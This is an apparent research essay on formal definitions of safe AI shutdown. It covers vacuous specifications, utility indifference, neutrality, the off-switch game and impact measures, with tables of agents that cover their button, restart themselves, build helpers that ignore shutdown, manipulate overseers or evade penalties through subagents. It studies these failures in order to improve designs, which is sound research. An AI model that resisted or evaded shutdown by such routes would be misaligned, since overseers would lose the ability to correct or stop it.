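| Orders the helper to cover the button | Passes | Passes vacuously | Fails |
| Watches the helper cover the button and lets it | Passes | Passes vacuously | Fails |
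| Ignores the button and keeps sorting | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Switches off, then restarts itself a step later | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sorts parcels while a visitor hangs a coat over the button | Passes | Passes vacuously | Fails |

The useful robot passes all three definitions, so they are satisfiable and don't exclude everything worth building. The idle robot passes too. It accepts shutdown, so it isn't a counterexample, but it shows that a designer needs a separate requirement for useful work. Without that requirement, a search for robots that satisfy the definitions could return one that never sorts a parcel.

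Vacuity is a much bigger problem for $D_2$. A robot that covers the button satisfies it, because the operator never gets to press. The check from hardware design detects this, because the robot still passes when we replace "off" with "false". In hardware, a vacuous pass often means an engineer forgot to include any requests in the model. Here the robot can create the vacuous case itself, by doing what the definition was supposed to rule out.

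$D_1$ catches the robot that covers the button but misses the one that orders the helper to cover it. This resembles the most common fault that Ma and colleagues found, because $D_1$ correctly describes what the robot does with its own hands but omits everything else that could block a shutdown.

$D_3$ rejects every robot in the table that leaves the operator unable to switch it off. But it is too strict, because it also rejects the useful robot when a visitor hangs a coat over the button. In a building where other people can reach the button, a robot might be able to guarantee $D_3$ only by guarding the button against everyone, which the designer didn't want. $D_3$ is also too permissive. If we change the useful robot only so that it restarts itself instead of staying off, $D_3$ still accepts it.

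The robot that lets the helper cover the button is a hard case. In that row and the last one, something else covers the button while the robot does nothing about it. Most people would excuse a robot that didn't notice the coat, and some would blame one that watched the helper and could easily have stopped it. "Prevents" seems to depend on what the robot knew and on what would have happened if it had acted differently, and none of the three formulas includes either. The checks take a few minutes in this environment and show where these attempts go wrong, though they don't provide a correct definition of "prevents".

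### When nobody knows the faults in advance

We could fill in the table easily because we already knew several ways for a robot to avoid being switched off. Mutants generally come from known faults. Amaral and colleagues took theirs from existing tools for other languages and from 1,475 commits that fixed bugs in Dafny projects. To build the reference specifications in their benchmark, Ma and colleagues also need a correct repair. They reject a specification if the buggy code satisfies it or if too many mutants of the repaired code do. When we write a safety definition for a very capable AI, we may have no correct system to start from, and the AI's most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has imagined.

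The people who write a specification may have the same blind spots as the people who test it. Chockler and colleagues note that if a specification doesn't capture some behaviour, the designer has probably overlooked it too, since the designer often writes the specification.

Hill's main result shows that testing for known faults can help very little. Hill had written a program that checks bundles of evidence and rejects those that don't support their stated results. It had 112 places where it could reject a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time, and in 75 cases no test failed. After Hill fixed four defects found by hand and added tests for them, the tests still covered only 37 of the original 112 places. Coverage rose to 112 of 119 when Hill wrote tests for the rejections systematically. This is one person's study of one program. Hill's own measuring tools also reported success seven times,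 in one case with a perfect score, when they had measured nothing.

These are good reasons not to treat passing the checks as proof that a definition is right. Ma and colleagues say that even their much more elaborate process can't guarantee that a specification matches what people intended. But the checks are still worth running, because the experience at IBM and the audit of CLEVER suggest that simple errors are common even in experts' work. If a robot can satisfy a definition by covering its off switch, there is little point in debating the definition's subtler failures.

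Some checks need neither mutants nor a reference system. A satisfiability check needs only the specification. Checking for vacuity normally requires a system, but *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies how to define and detect vacuity in a specification before any system exists.

Human judgment of individual cases can also stand in for a reference system. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a small controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A researcher could choose hard cases for a safety definition in the same way. $D_1$ and $D_3$ give different results for the robot that lets the helper cover the button, so it would be useful to ask people about that case before choosing between the two definitions.

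A breaker's failure stories can also supply mutants. Once somebody has described a robot that delegates the blocking to a helper, every later definition of safe shutdown can be tested against it with almost no extra work. But somebody has to think of the story first. All three definitions accept the robot that restarts itself, and without that row, the table would not have shown that $D_3$ is too permissive.

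## When a counterexample is found: repairs to definitions of safe shutdown

A parcel robot that switches off and then restarts itself satisfies all three shutdown definitions in the previous section, so each is too permissive. It is less clear whether to add a clause about restarting, claim less for the definitions, or drop them and try something else.

Mathematicians face the same choice. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a philosophical study of how theorems change under criticism, takes Euler's formula as its main example. For a solid with $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ flat faces, the formula is

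$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube fits, since $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But Campbell points out in *Grappling with Monsters* that a solid shaped like a picture frame doesn't. If its joints are mitred, it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$.

A mathematician can give up the formula, which Lakatos calls "surrender". "Monster-barring" means denying that the frame is a proper polyhedron. "Exception-barring" means keeping the formula but restricting it, either by excluding solids with holes or by retreating to a class that seems safe, such as solids with no dents. In the last option, "lemma-incorporation", the mathematician goes back to the proof. A well-known proof of the formula removes one face and stretches the rest out flat. That can't be done with a frame, so the mathematician restricts the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way.

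We have the same options with the restarting robot. We could insist that it did switch off, and that the definitions were right to accept it. We could forbid robots to restart themselves, or apply the definitions only to robots without timers. Or we could ask why we thought it was enough to require that the robot be off one step after a press. We had assumed that a robot that is off stays off until a person turns it on. If we write that assumption into the definitions, they exclude both the robot that restarts itself and one that a helper machine restarts, a case nobody had mentioned.

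### The nearest unblocked strategy

Repairing a safety rule differs from repairing a mathematical claim such as Euler's formula, because an AI may search for gaps in the rule. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which sets out an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of designers who tell an AI to make people happy. They discover that its best plan is to give everyone heroin, so they add a penalty for that. The AI then finds another drug with much the same effect. Each penalty seems to work until the AI gains new options, and then the AI chooses the option most like the forbidden plan that doesn't trigger the penalty.

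An AI forbidden to use one strategy is likely to switch to a similar one when it chooses actions for their consequences, its designers can't list every similar strategy, and it has no complete account of what they value. But a ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses works, because we can check the other eight squares. *Nearest unblocked strategy* therefore recommends listing the strategies an AI may use instead of the ones it may not.

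*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky et al., 2015) makes the same argument about penalties for deception. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The paper compares such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. It seeks instead a definition under which the AI has no reason to resist.

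### Five requirements and a compensation

Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button and a normal goal, $U_N$, which its programmers may have specified badly. They want a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
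4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues $U_N$.

Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 units of utility to an agent and shutting down is worth 1. If the agent expects its programmers to press the shutdown button, it will give up as much as 9 units to block the button. If the designer raises the value of shutdown to 16, the agent will give up as much as 6 units to get the button pressed. An agent that couldn't reach the button might even do something harmful so that its programmers would press it. Adding a compensation of exactly 9 to the original value of shutdown makes the two outcomes equal and removes both motives.

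A fixed compensation soon goes out of date. If the agent finds an opportunity that makes running on worth 50, it again has a reason to block the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to its own destruction, so that it wouldn't try to take control of a detonator that people kept in case it turned on them. Soares and colleagues use a version in which the compensation $f$ depends on the agent's first action, $a_1$:

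$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

$U_S$ is a utility function that rewards shutting down. In the example, $f = 10 - 1 = 9$. The agent provably shuts down after a press, and it provably ranks its first actions only by $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$. It therefore won't give up any of that expected utility to make a press more or less likely.

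### What the compensation left out

Because the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, it won't give up any to keep the button working. If a wire is fraying and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent doesn't repair it.

The problem is worse with helpers. Suppose the agent can save 0.1 by building a helper that ignores the button. If someone pressed the button, the helper would carry on and do serious damage, which $U_S$ scores at −100.

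| Helper | Running on | Shutdown, before compensation | Compensation | Shutdown, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

The agent builds the helper that ignores the button, because the compensation makes up the difference however bad the shutdown would be. The minus sign in front of $U_S$ causes this problem. A page on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Utility indifference*, discusses a related formula and warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

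The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose $U_N$ gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ would be 10, and the compensation would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if committing to press the button on tails could prevent tails. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent without access to its button might instead commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people would shut it down.

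All these faults follow from the theorem that made the compensation attractive. A clause about helpers wouldn't fix the coin case, and Soares and colleagues also found that requirements 4 and 5 are in tension. An agent that pursues exactly $U_N$ until its button is pressed has to take the saving of 0.1. To repair the definition, someone must decide how much of its resources the agent should use to keep itself and its helpers easy to shut down. Setting no limit is a poor choice, because the agent might use up valuable resources checking its button again and again.

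Changing the compensation formula doesn't necessarily help. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simpler version, in which the compensation equals whatever the agent expects once it reaches a situation where it may have to shut down. An agent that can foresee such situations may still avoid them.

*Human Control* (2023) makes a more limited claim for indifference, proving that the method produces a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions if several conditions hold. For example, the human must stay vigilant, caution must have no downside for the agent, and the agent's earlier actions must leave it able to obey, including by shutting down any subagents. This exception-barring gives designers a useful list of things to check. But the condition about subagents excludes the helper counterexample by assumption, so a designer would need some other way to guarantee that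 the condition holds.

### Other goals and a negative result

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports agents that meet all five requirements and a sixth. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents both behave as if they were certain never to be shut down. They would have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to the button, and they would make long-term investments even if people were almost sure to shut them down before the investments paid off. If he is right, Holtman's agents don't achieve the purpose of requirement 4.

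*Absolutist AI* (2023) gives up indifference. Its agent would prefer to keep running, but has duties not to interfere with the shutdown button and to comply when it is pressed. The paper concedes that the agent will be motivated to look for loopholes in these duties, which is the problem that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead makes shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off. This brings back the problem of an agent that gains when the button is pressed and may manipulate people into pressing it, though the paper argues that the problem isn't so serious.

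More generally, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, a shut-down agent earns nothing, catastrophic states earn positive rewards, and the agent can tamper with its reward to fix it permanently at more than twice the ordinary maximum. A plain reward maximizer fails here because it loses reward by shutting down during a catastrophe. However, the theorem fixes the value of shutdown at zero, and indifference works by adjusting that value. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on plain reward maximizers, but it doesn't show that every repair must fail.

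### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley made a more thorough change, which allows the agent to have preferences only between histories of the same length. A history here is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is how long that takes. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

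This seems to imply that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, every length has some probability, so it is choosing between lotteries over the same lengths. Thornley also assumes that competent agents don't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference among them. For example, someone who would happily take any flavour of ice cream won't pay the shop extra to make pistachio more likely. With a few other conditions, this implies what Thornley calls Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

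Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, and people want to shut it down. It can allow this, or it can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |

Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing gives 1.2, so an agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares the choices one column at a time and allows the shutdown, because allowing is better in both columns. Thornley proves that such an agent never resists when resisting is worse in this sense, and argues that it nearly always is, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power.

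The agent acts as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, which is an improvement on acting as if shutdown will never come. With a further condition that sets how much weight it gives each possible shutdown time, it can plan for a likely early shutdown. It can also give up \$1 now for \$3 later.

Thornley also presents several cases against the proposal. In one, the agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley's answer is to provide several ways of shutting the agent down. In another case, which Thornley credits to suggestions by Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt, an agent that resists and survives takes its survival as evidence that it is powerful and can make 10 paperclips at the next step. Resisting is then better in the right-hand column, and the theorem doesn't apply. Thornley replies that surviving after very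 little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly and would almost always fail. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a prediction about what agents will infer, which the proof doesn't cover.

A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn \$1 for its user by working, with a 1% chance of shutdown before it earns another \$100. If it steals instead, it gets \$2, but the chance of shutdown before the \$100 rises to 99%. Stealing earns \$1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it steals, even though working earns \$100 on average and stealing earns \$3. Thornley points out that people could still shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

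The problem of managing the news also recurs for neutral agents. Suppose an unlucky coin toss leads to a long run that earns \$2 in total. After a lucky toss, people will probably shut the agent down early, when it has earned \$2, but if they don't, it earns \$5 over a long run. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is lucky. This raises the probability of a long run worth \$5 from 0.1 to 0.4, and the average earnings over all long runs from \$2.50 to \$3.33. Short runs earn \$2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot. Soares and colleagues had hoped that reasoning about what an action causes, instead of what it indicates, might fix this problem, but Thornley notes that it can also affect agents that reason causally.

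Once the toss is over, a neutral agent has no reason to spend resources on resistance, so it can manage the news only if it can bind itself or a helper in advance. Such binding takes resources, and Thornley expects the ways that use the fewest resources to be easy for people to notice.

Helpers also remain a problem. Thornley argues that an agent can easily copy itself, which would produce more neutral agents, whereas producing capable agents that aren't neutral would require a new and difficult training process. But a helper may be neither a copy nor very capable, like the machine that covered the parcel robot's button.

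### Experiments with neutral agents

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to have these preferences in a gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to boards that the agents haven't seen. Each board contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same board many times without remembering its earlier games, and its reward for a coin of value $c$ is

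$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $i$ is the number of the current game, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. $m$ is the most it could collect in a game this long, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. If there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long game in all of the first four games, then in the fifth game the formula multiplies its reward by 0.81 if it chooses the long game again and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

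On 200 new boards, the agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the learning algorithm. A score of 1 means an even split between two lengths, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents collected 74% of what was available at their chosen length, compared with 64–67% for the agents with an ordinary reward. A small language model trained in a similar way chose the long option in 436 of 1,000 new questions and the short one in the other 564, and always took the best coin for the length it chose.

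Cullen and colleagues then gave language models the option of influencing a human overseer to avoid shutdown. Models with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases and the neutral models in 47%. The drop is large, but the theory predicts 0%, because leaving the overseer alone earned more at each run length. A model that had learned only to pick at random between long and short runs would influence the overseer about half the time. The training instilled the preferences that Thornley's definition requires, but this test gives little evidence that it also instilled Neutrality. Cullen and colleagues plan to test a stronger version of Neutrality directly.

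A 2025 proposal by Hudson trains agents to act as if they could refuse shutdown requests without losing anything, but to accept the requests when they come. This resembles acting as if shutdown will never come, so the helper counterexample would be a good early test of the proposal.

### An attack on the problem itself

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game contains a thousand more coins, so there is no limit to what it can lose. It can still get a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each game only with the best possible game of the same length. They acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by "useful".

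Thornley wants to prevent agents from delaying their own shutdown whenever they can gain by it, so some of the loss that Thorstad describes follows from the desideratum itself. How much of that loss to accept depends on how requirements 4 and 5 are balanced, which Soares and colleagues left open. The agent that steals is a stronger objection, because the user loses \$97 on average and nobody wanted an earlier shutdown.

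Thorstad would also narrow the problem to whether agents shut down on request when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, since only those cases matter to the argument that AI might cause one. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, and an agent could similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, an idea that the off-switch game makes precise. This answer works for an agent that cares what people want. It offers much less protection when training has failed to produce such an agent, which is the case Thornley's proposal is meant for.

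The requirements have become less demanding over time. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This list drops the separate requirement for helpers, and Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown. There may be good reasons for each change, but a definition can appear to improve simply because it has to meet fewer requirements.

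### Progress, or the same fault in a new place?

The repairs made progress on the agent's direct motive to block or press the button. A fixed compensation fails whenever the agent's prospects change. Indifference removes the motive in a toy model, and Neutrality does so without making the agent plan as if it will run forever. The counterexamples have also become harder to construct. An indifferent agent lets its button break to avoid a trivial loss, but the counterexample to Neutrality needs an agent that manages the news, commits itself in advance and accepts a loss to do so. It is a good sign if each new counterexample needs more assumptions, as in the contest for eliciting latent knowledge.

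But helpers and managing the news both remain problems after a complete change of definition, which suggests that the change moved part of the fault rather than removing it. Managing the news arises because the indifferent agent judges an action by what happens if nobody presses the button, and the neutral agent judges it by what happens at each length. Both can therefore gain by changing which outcomes fall into which group, without making any outcome better. Lakatos's method would be to look for the step in the argument that assumes they can't do this. Banning mechanical arms and resisting robots would leave that assumption in place, and the agent could look for another way to sort the outcomes.

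*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes the rules Lakatos later gave for learning from refutations, one of which is to check whether a new concept also appears in the proofs of other theorems. Similarly, a repair to the shutdown definitions would be more convincing if it dealt with both helpers and managing the news, especially if it was designed for only one of them.

Experiments could also test the repairs. If *Nearest unblocked strategy* is right, the failures should return whenever the agent gets new options. The boards that Cullen and colleagues used contain walls, coins and a delay button, so an agent cannot build a helper or commit itself in advance. Researchers could train neutral agents on simple boards and then add a helper that is easy to build and ignores the button, or an arm that the agent can set before a coin toss. They could keep adding options and use stronger planners.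 If resistance stayed close to zero, that would be good evidence that the definition is converging on what people want. If resistance disappeared after each round of retraining but returned with the next new option, the repairs would only be moving the fault from one option to another.

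## Failures that a small environment cannot contain

On the boards that Cullen and colleagues used, an agent that would build a helper at the first opportunity gets the same score as one that never would. Every toy environment has limits of this kind, because a test can reveal a failure only if the environment has the states, actions and information channels that the failure needs. In symbols, if $E$ is the environment, at least one policy $\pi$ must satisfy

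$$P(\text{failure} \mid \pi, E) > 0.$$

If no policy does, even the worst agent passes, and the pass is vacuous.

### What most grids leave out

The agents in the nine grids of Leike and colleagues can only move up, down, left or right. They left out problems with several agents, problems of overseeing work that people can't easily judge, and problems in which the agent learns its reward from people. Leike and colleagues thought these problems important but found them harder to express as grids, so their collection is weighted towards failures that are easy to express that way.

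An agent on these boards can't build or recruit another agent, and it can't deceive anyone. In the absent-supervisor grid, a coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether the supervisor is present, and the agent knows the result. Nobody watches the agent or forms a belief about it. Leike and colleagues mention an earlier toy problem by Stuart Armstrong in which the supervisor sees only part of the board and the agent can block the view. This small addition makes a simple kind of concealment possible.

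In most grids, the agent also can't change its own program or reward. Leike and colleagues point out that a real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world. Their whisky grid allows one narrow exception, since drinking the whisky raises the agent's rate of random moves to 0.9, but the agent still can't copy itself or rewrite its goal.

Errors in the agent's model of the world are harder to include. The lava grid has one about where the safe crossing is, because the crossing moves by a cell after training. Both algorithms coped badly, sometimes running straight at the lava. But none of the nine grids has an agent with beliefs about what people want, so they can't show what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

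### A robot that prefers to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 or −1 to the human with equal chance, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +2 and vetoes it otherwise, for an average of 1. The robot therefore waits. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action and the human chooses rationally, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

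$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

The first term is the good that the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm that a veto prevents. In the example they are 1 and 0.5, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This approach is attractive after the trouble with compensation because the robot needs no special clause about off switches.

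The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the switch goes off at random, as it might in a lightning strike, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. Leike and colleagues list uncertainty about the reward among the proposed solutions to the problem that the off-switch grid represents. But in the grid, a coin toss decides whether the agent freezes, so an interruption gives no information about whether the agent's plan is good. An uncertain robot would therefore have as much reason as any other reward maximizer to disable the switch. Because the grid lacks the informative human choice that the good behaviour needs, a failure there would be unfair evidence against using reward uncertainty as a solution.

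A robot has less incentive to wait for a human's decision if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In the +2/−1 example, if the human chooses wrongly 1% of the time, the robot waits only if it thinks the chance of harm is above about 2%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and argues that the original paper's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

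Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a failure that can't occur in their game, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

### A robot that is wrong about what people want

The game also assumes the robot's uncertainty is accurate. Suppose the action is still worth +2 or −1 with equal chance, but the robot starts out believing the chance of harm is one in a thousand. With a human who errs 1% of the time, the robot calculates that asking would do more harm than good, so it acts at once. The human gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.985 if the robot had asked.

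Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left mistaken models to future work, and Ryan Carey studied them in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL is the general theory of robots that learn a human's goals by cooperating with the human. Carey's games put the mistake in the robot's reward function, and he notes that, with trivial changes, a mistaken prior would cause the same problems. The human is equally likely to have either of two sets of preferences. A risky action is worth 2 under one set and −50 under the other, while a safe action is always worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

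The human can tell the robot which set of preferences is the real one. But the faulty robot prefers the risky action under both sets, so no instruction changes what it does. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most any game can earn is 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then changes the game one piece at a time.

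| Change to the robot or the game | What the faulty robot does when people want it off | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides for itself whether to obey | Carries on | No |
| Robot must obey a shutdown command | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 |
| Same robot, with a path around the place where the button works | Takes the path | No |
| Robot gets compensation for shutdown, and the path costs it a little | Shuts down | Yes |
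| Robot gets compensation for shutdown, and the path earns it a little | Takes the path | No |

The second and third rows use the same robot and differ only in whether the board has a way round. In the last two rows, the environment contains everything required for the failure, but a trivial penalty on the detour is enough to hide it. A designer who happened to include such a penalty would conclude that compensation works.

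Carey doesn't dispute the theorem, which holds if the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors. He objects that people want a shutdown button mainly for when something else has gone wrong. His faulty robot is an extreme case, since it assigns the truth zero probability and so can't learn it. A robot that considered more possibilities would be harder to fool, but Carey argues that reasoning about everything that could matter is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own and that works even when other parts of the system fail.

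### A robot that builds another robot

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. It passed in all five grids where Turner and colleagues tested it, but none of those grids contained parts that the agent could build into another robot. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) adds such parts. In its example, a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the measure penalizes it for changing how quickly it could reach a red button. It can assemble a second robot from three pieces nearby.

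Suppose first that the measure compares each action with doing nothing at that step. A robot that stands still incurs no penalty, whatever anyone else does, so it only has to avoid a penalty while building the second robot. Armstrong's robot does this by programming the second one to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. During those two turns, the first robot could still walk to the red button as easily as before, so the measure shows no change. After that, the first robot stands still permanently while the second acts.

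The trick is harder when the measure looks ahead to the results of continued inaction, as in Turner et al. and Krakovna et al., and the second robot has to accept some limits. Armstrong therefore also considers a measure that compares the world with one where the robot never acted, and that penalizes the robot only for gaining ability. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. The quickest route to the blue button takes nine turns but passes closer to the red one, so the robot would have to take a detour, for a total of 28 turns. It is faster to stay put and send a second robot down the short route, provided that building it takes fewer than 19 turns. The second robot passes right beside the red button, but the measure counts only how quickly the first robot could get there, which is still eight moves.

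This trick avoids the penalty only if the second robot doesn't obey the first. If the first robot could get the red button pressed in one move by ordering the second to go south, the penalty would return. The measure therefore rewards the robot for giving up control of what it builds, which a designer would not want.

Armstrong notes limits to this argument. In the second version, the second robot still can't press the red button without a penalty. Measures that penalize loss of ability also work better when the comparison is with never acting, because a robot that gives its only legs to a helper can no longer reach anything itself. With many auxiliary goals, the second robot would have to satisfy many constraints at once, though it only has to bring the penalty below what the first robot would incur by doing the job itself.

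The obvious repair is to count the second robot's abilities as well, but that requires defining what counts as a second robot. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could serve the same purpose, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder would do if it decided to turn. The robot may not even need a helper. If it can lock its own steering so that it can't turn towards the red button, it can walk straight past without gaining any ability to reach it. The failure requires only that the agent can restrict its own future actions, and a grid could include that with one extra move.

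### The case for small environments

Armstrong's attack and Carey's games all fit on a small board. Daniel Jackson's small-scope hypothesis, from software engineering, is that most faults show up in some small instance. Alloy, a tool for checking software designs, relies on this hypothesis. An engineer sets a limit, such as five objects of each kind, and Alloy looks for a counterexample among all the instances within that limit. Five relations among five objects allow about $10^{37}$ instances, so Alloy translates the search into a logic problem that a solver can usually settle without checking each one.

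Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, tested the idea on ten Java data structures. They made 200 to 300 copies of each program, planted one fault in each copy, and ran it on every valid input up to a size between four and seven. These inputs exposed more than 90% of the faults in eight of the ten programs and nearly 90% in the other two. Some of the remaining faults don't change what the program does, so no input could expose them. The same number of inputs, chosen at random from a range that included larger ones, usually exposed no more faults.

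The exact size can matter, however. One planted fault was in a loop that removes an item from a tree. Tests with trees of up to four items run every line and branch of the code, but the loop never runs more than once, and the faulty version behaves correctly. With five items, the loop should run twice, but in the faulty version it never stops.

Real failures show a similar pattern. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five large distributed systems. Such systems often run on many machines, but three were enough to produce 98% of the failures. Only one failure needed a much larger system, with more than 1,024 simultaneous connections.

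But three machines are enough only if the test includes the events that cause the failure. Of the failures, 77% required more than one event, and the order of those events usually mattered. Adding a machine to a running system was necessary in 15% of the failures, and losing contact with one was necessary in 24%. A test that never added a machine would miss that 15%, however many machines it started with. The evidence from software supports using environments with few objects, but not leaving out whole kinds of event.

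The hypothesis also concerns all instances up to some size, and five or nine hand-picked grids are only a few of these. Researchers who want to rely on it should generate and test every grid up to a size limit.

### When the hypothesis should carry over

For some specifications, small instances are provably enough. Momtahan's *A Simple Small Model Theorem for Alloy* considers systems that can only input, output, copy and compare for equality the items of a given type. The theorem gives a threshold number of items, and if there is no counterexample at the threshold, adding more items won't produce one. A shutdown rule that only checks whether the person at the button is the registered operator might qualify, with people as the type, but a rule that counts votes among the operators wouldn't, because counting isn't one of the allowed operations.

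Safety definitions will rarely satisfy such conditions, but many of their faults are logical in the same sense. The shutdown rule that a robot satisfies by covering its button fails in an environment with one robot and one button, and the five-and-ten agent fails with only two banknotes to choose between. These faults follow from the form of the definition, and a larger environment would only make them harder to see.

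Other failures appear only at scale. In the latent-knowledge problem, an honest reporter may be simpler than one that imitates a human when the predictor is small, but more complicated once the predictor reasons about atoms. An experiment with small predictors would then favour the honest reporter for its simplicity, an advantage it loses as the predictor grows. Adding a missing action to the board wouldn't fix this, because the reversal depends on the predictor's size. Researchers can measure how the two kinds of reporter change with size, but extrapolating from those measurements is riskier than generalizing from a logical fault.

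A small environment can show some of the failures that need a capable planner, but not all of them. A learning algorithm that has trouble crossing a lava field is unlikely to discover a plan like building a second robot and making it wait two turns. On a small board, though, a researcher can often find such a plan by computing the best policy instead of training an agent. This works only for plans made of moves that the researcher has written into the rules, so it can't show an agent finding a new way to persuade its overseer.

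### A check to make before the test

Researchers could check in advance whether an environment can reveal a given failure. They would name the failure, list what it needs, and write a deliberately bad agent, like the mutants used in software testing, to see whether it can commit the failure there. If the agent succeeds, the environment meets the condition at the start of this section. If nobody can write an agent that succeeds, the environment probably lacks something the failure needs, and the list suggests what.

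| Failure | What it needs | A small way to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Evading a side-effect penalty | A way for the agent to limit its own future actions | Spare parts, or a lock on its steering |
| Hiding misbehaviour | An overseer who acts on what they see | A supervisor whose view the agent can block |
| Overriding a correct veto | Beliefs about people's wishes that can be false | A sign error in one robot out of ten |
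| Disabling the switch to investigate first | A second source of information about the plan | A tile that reveals whether the action is good |

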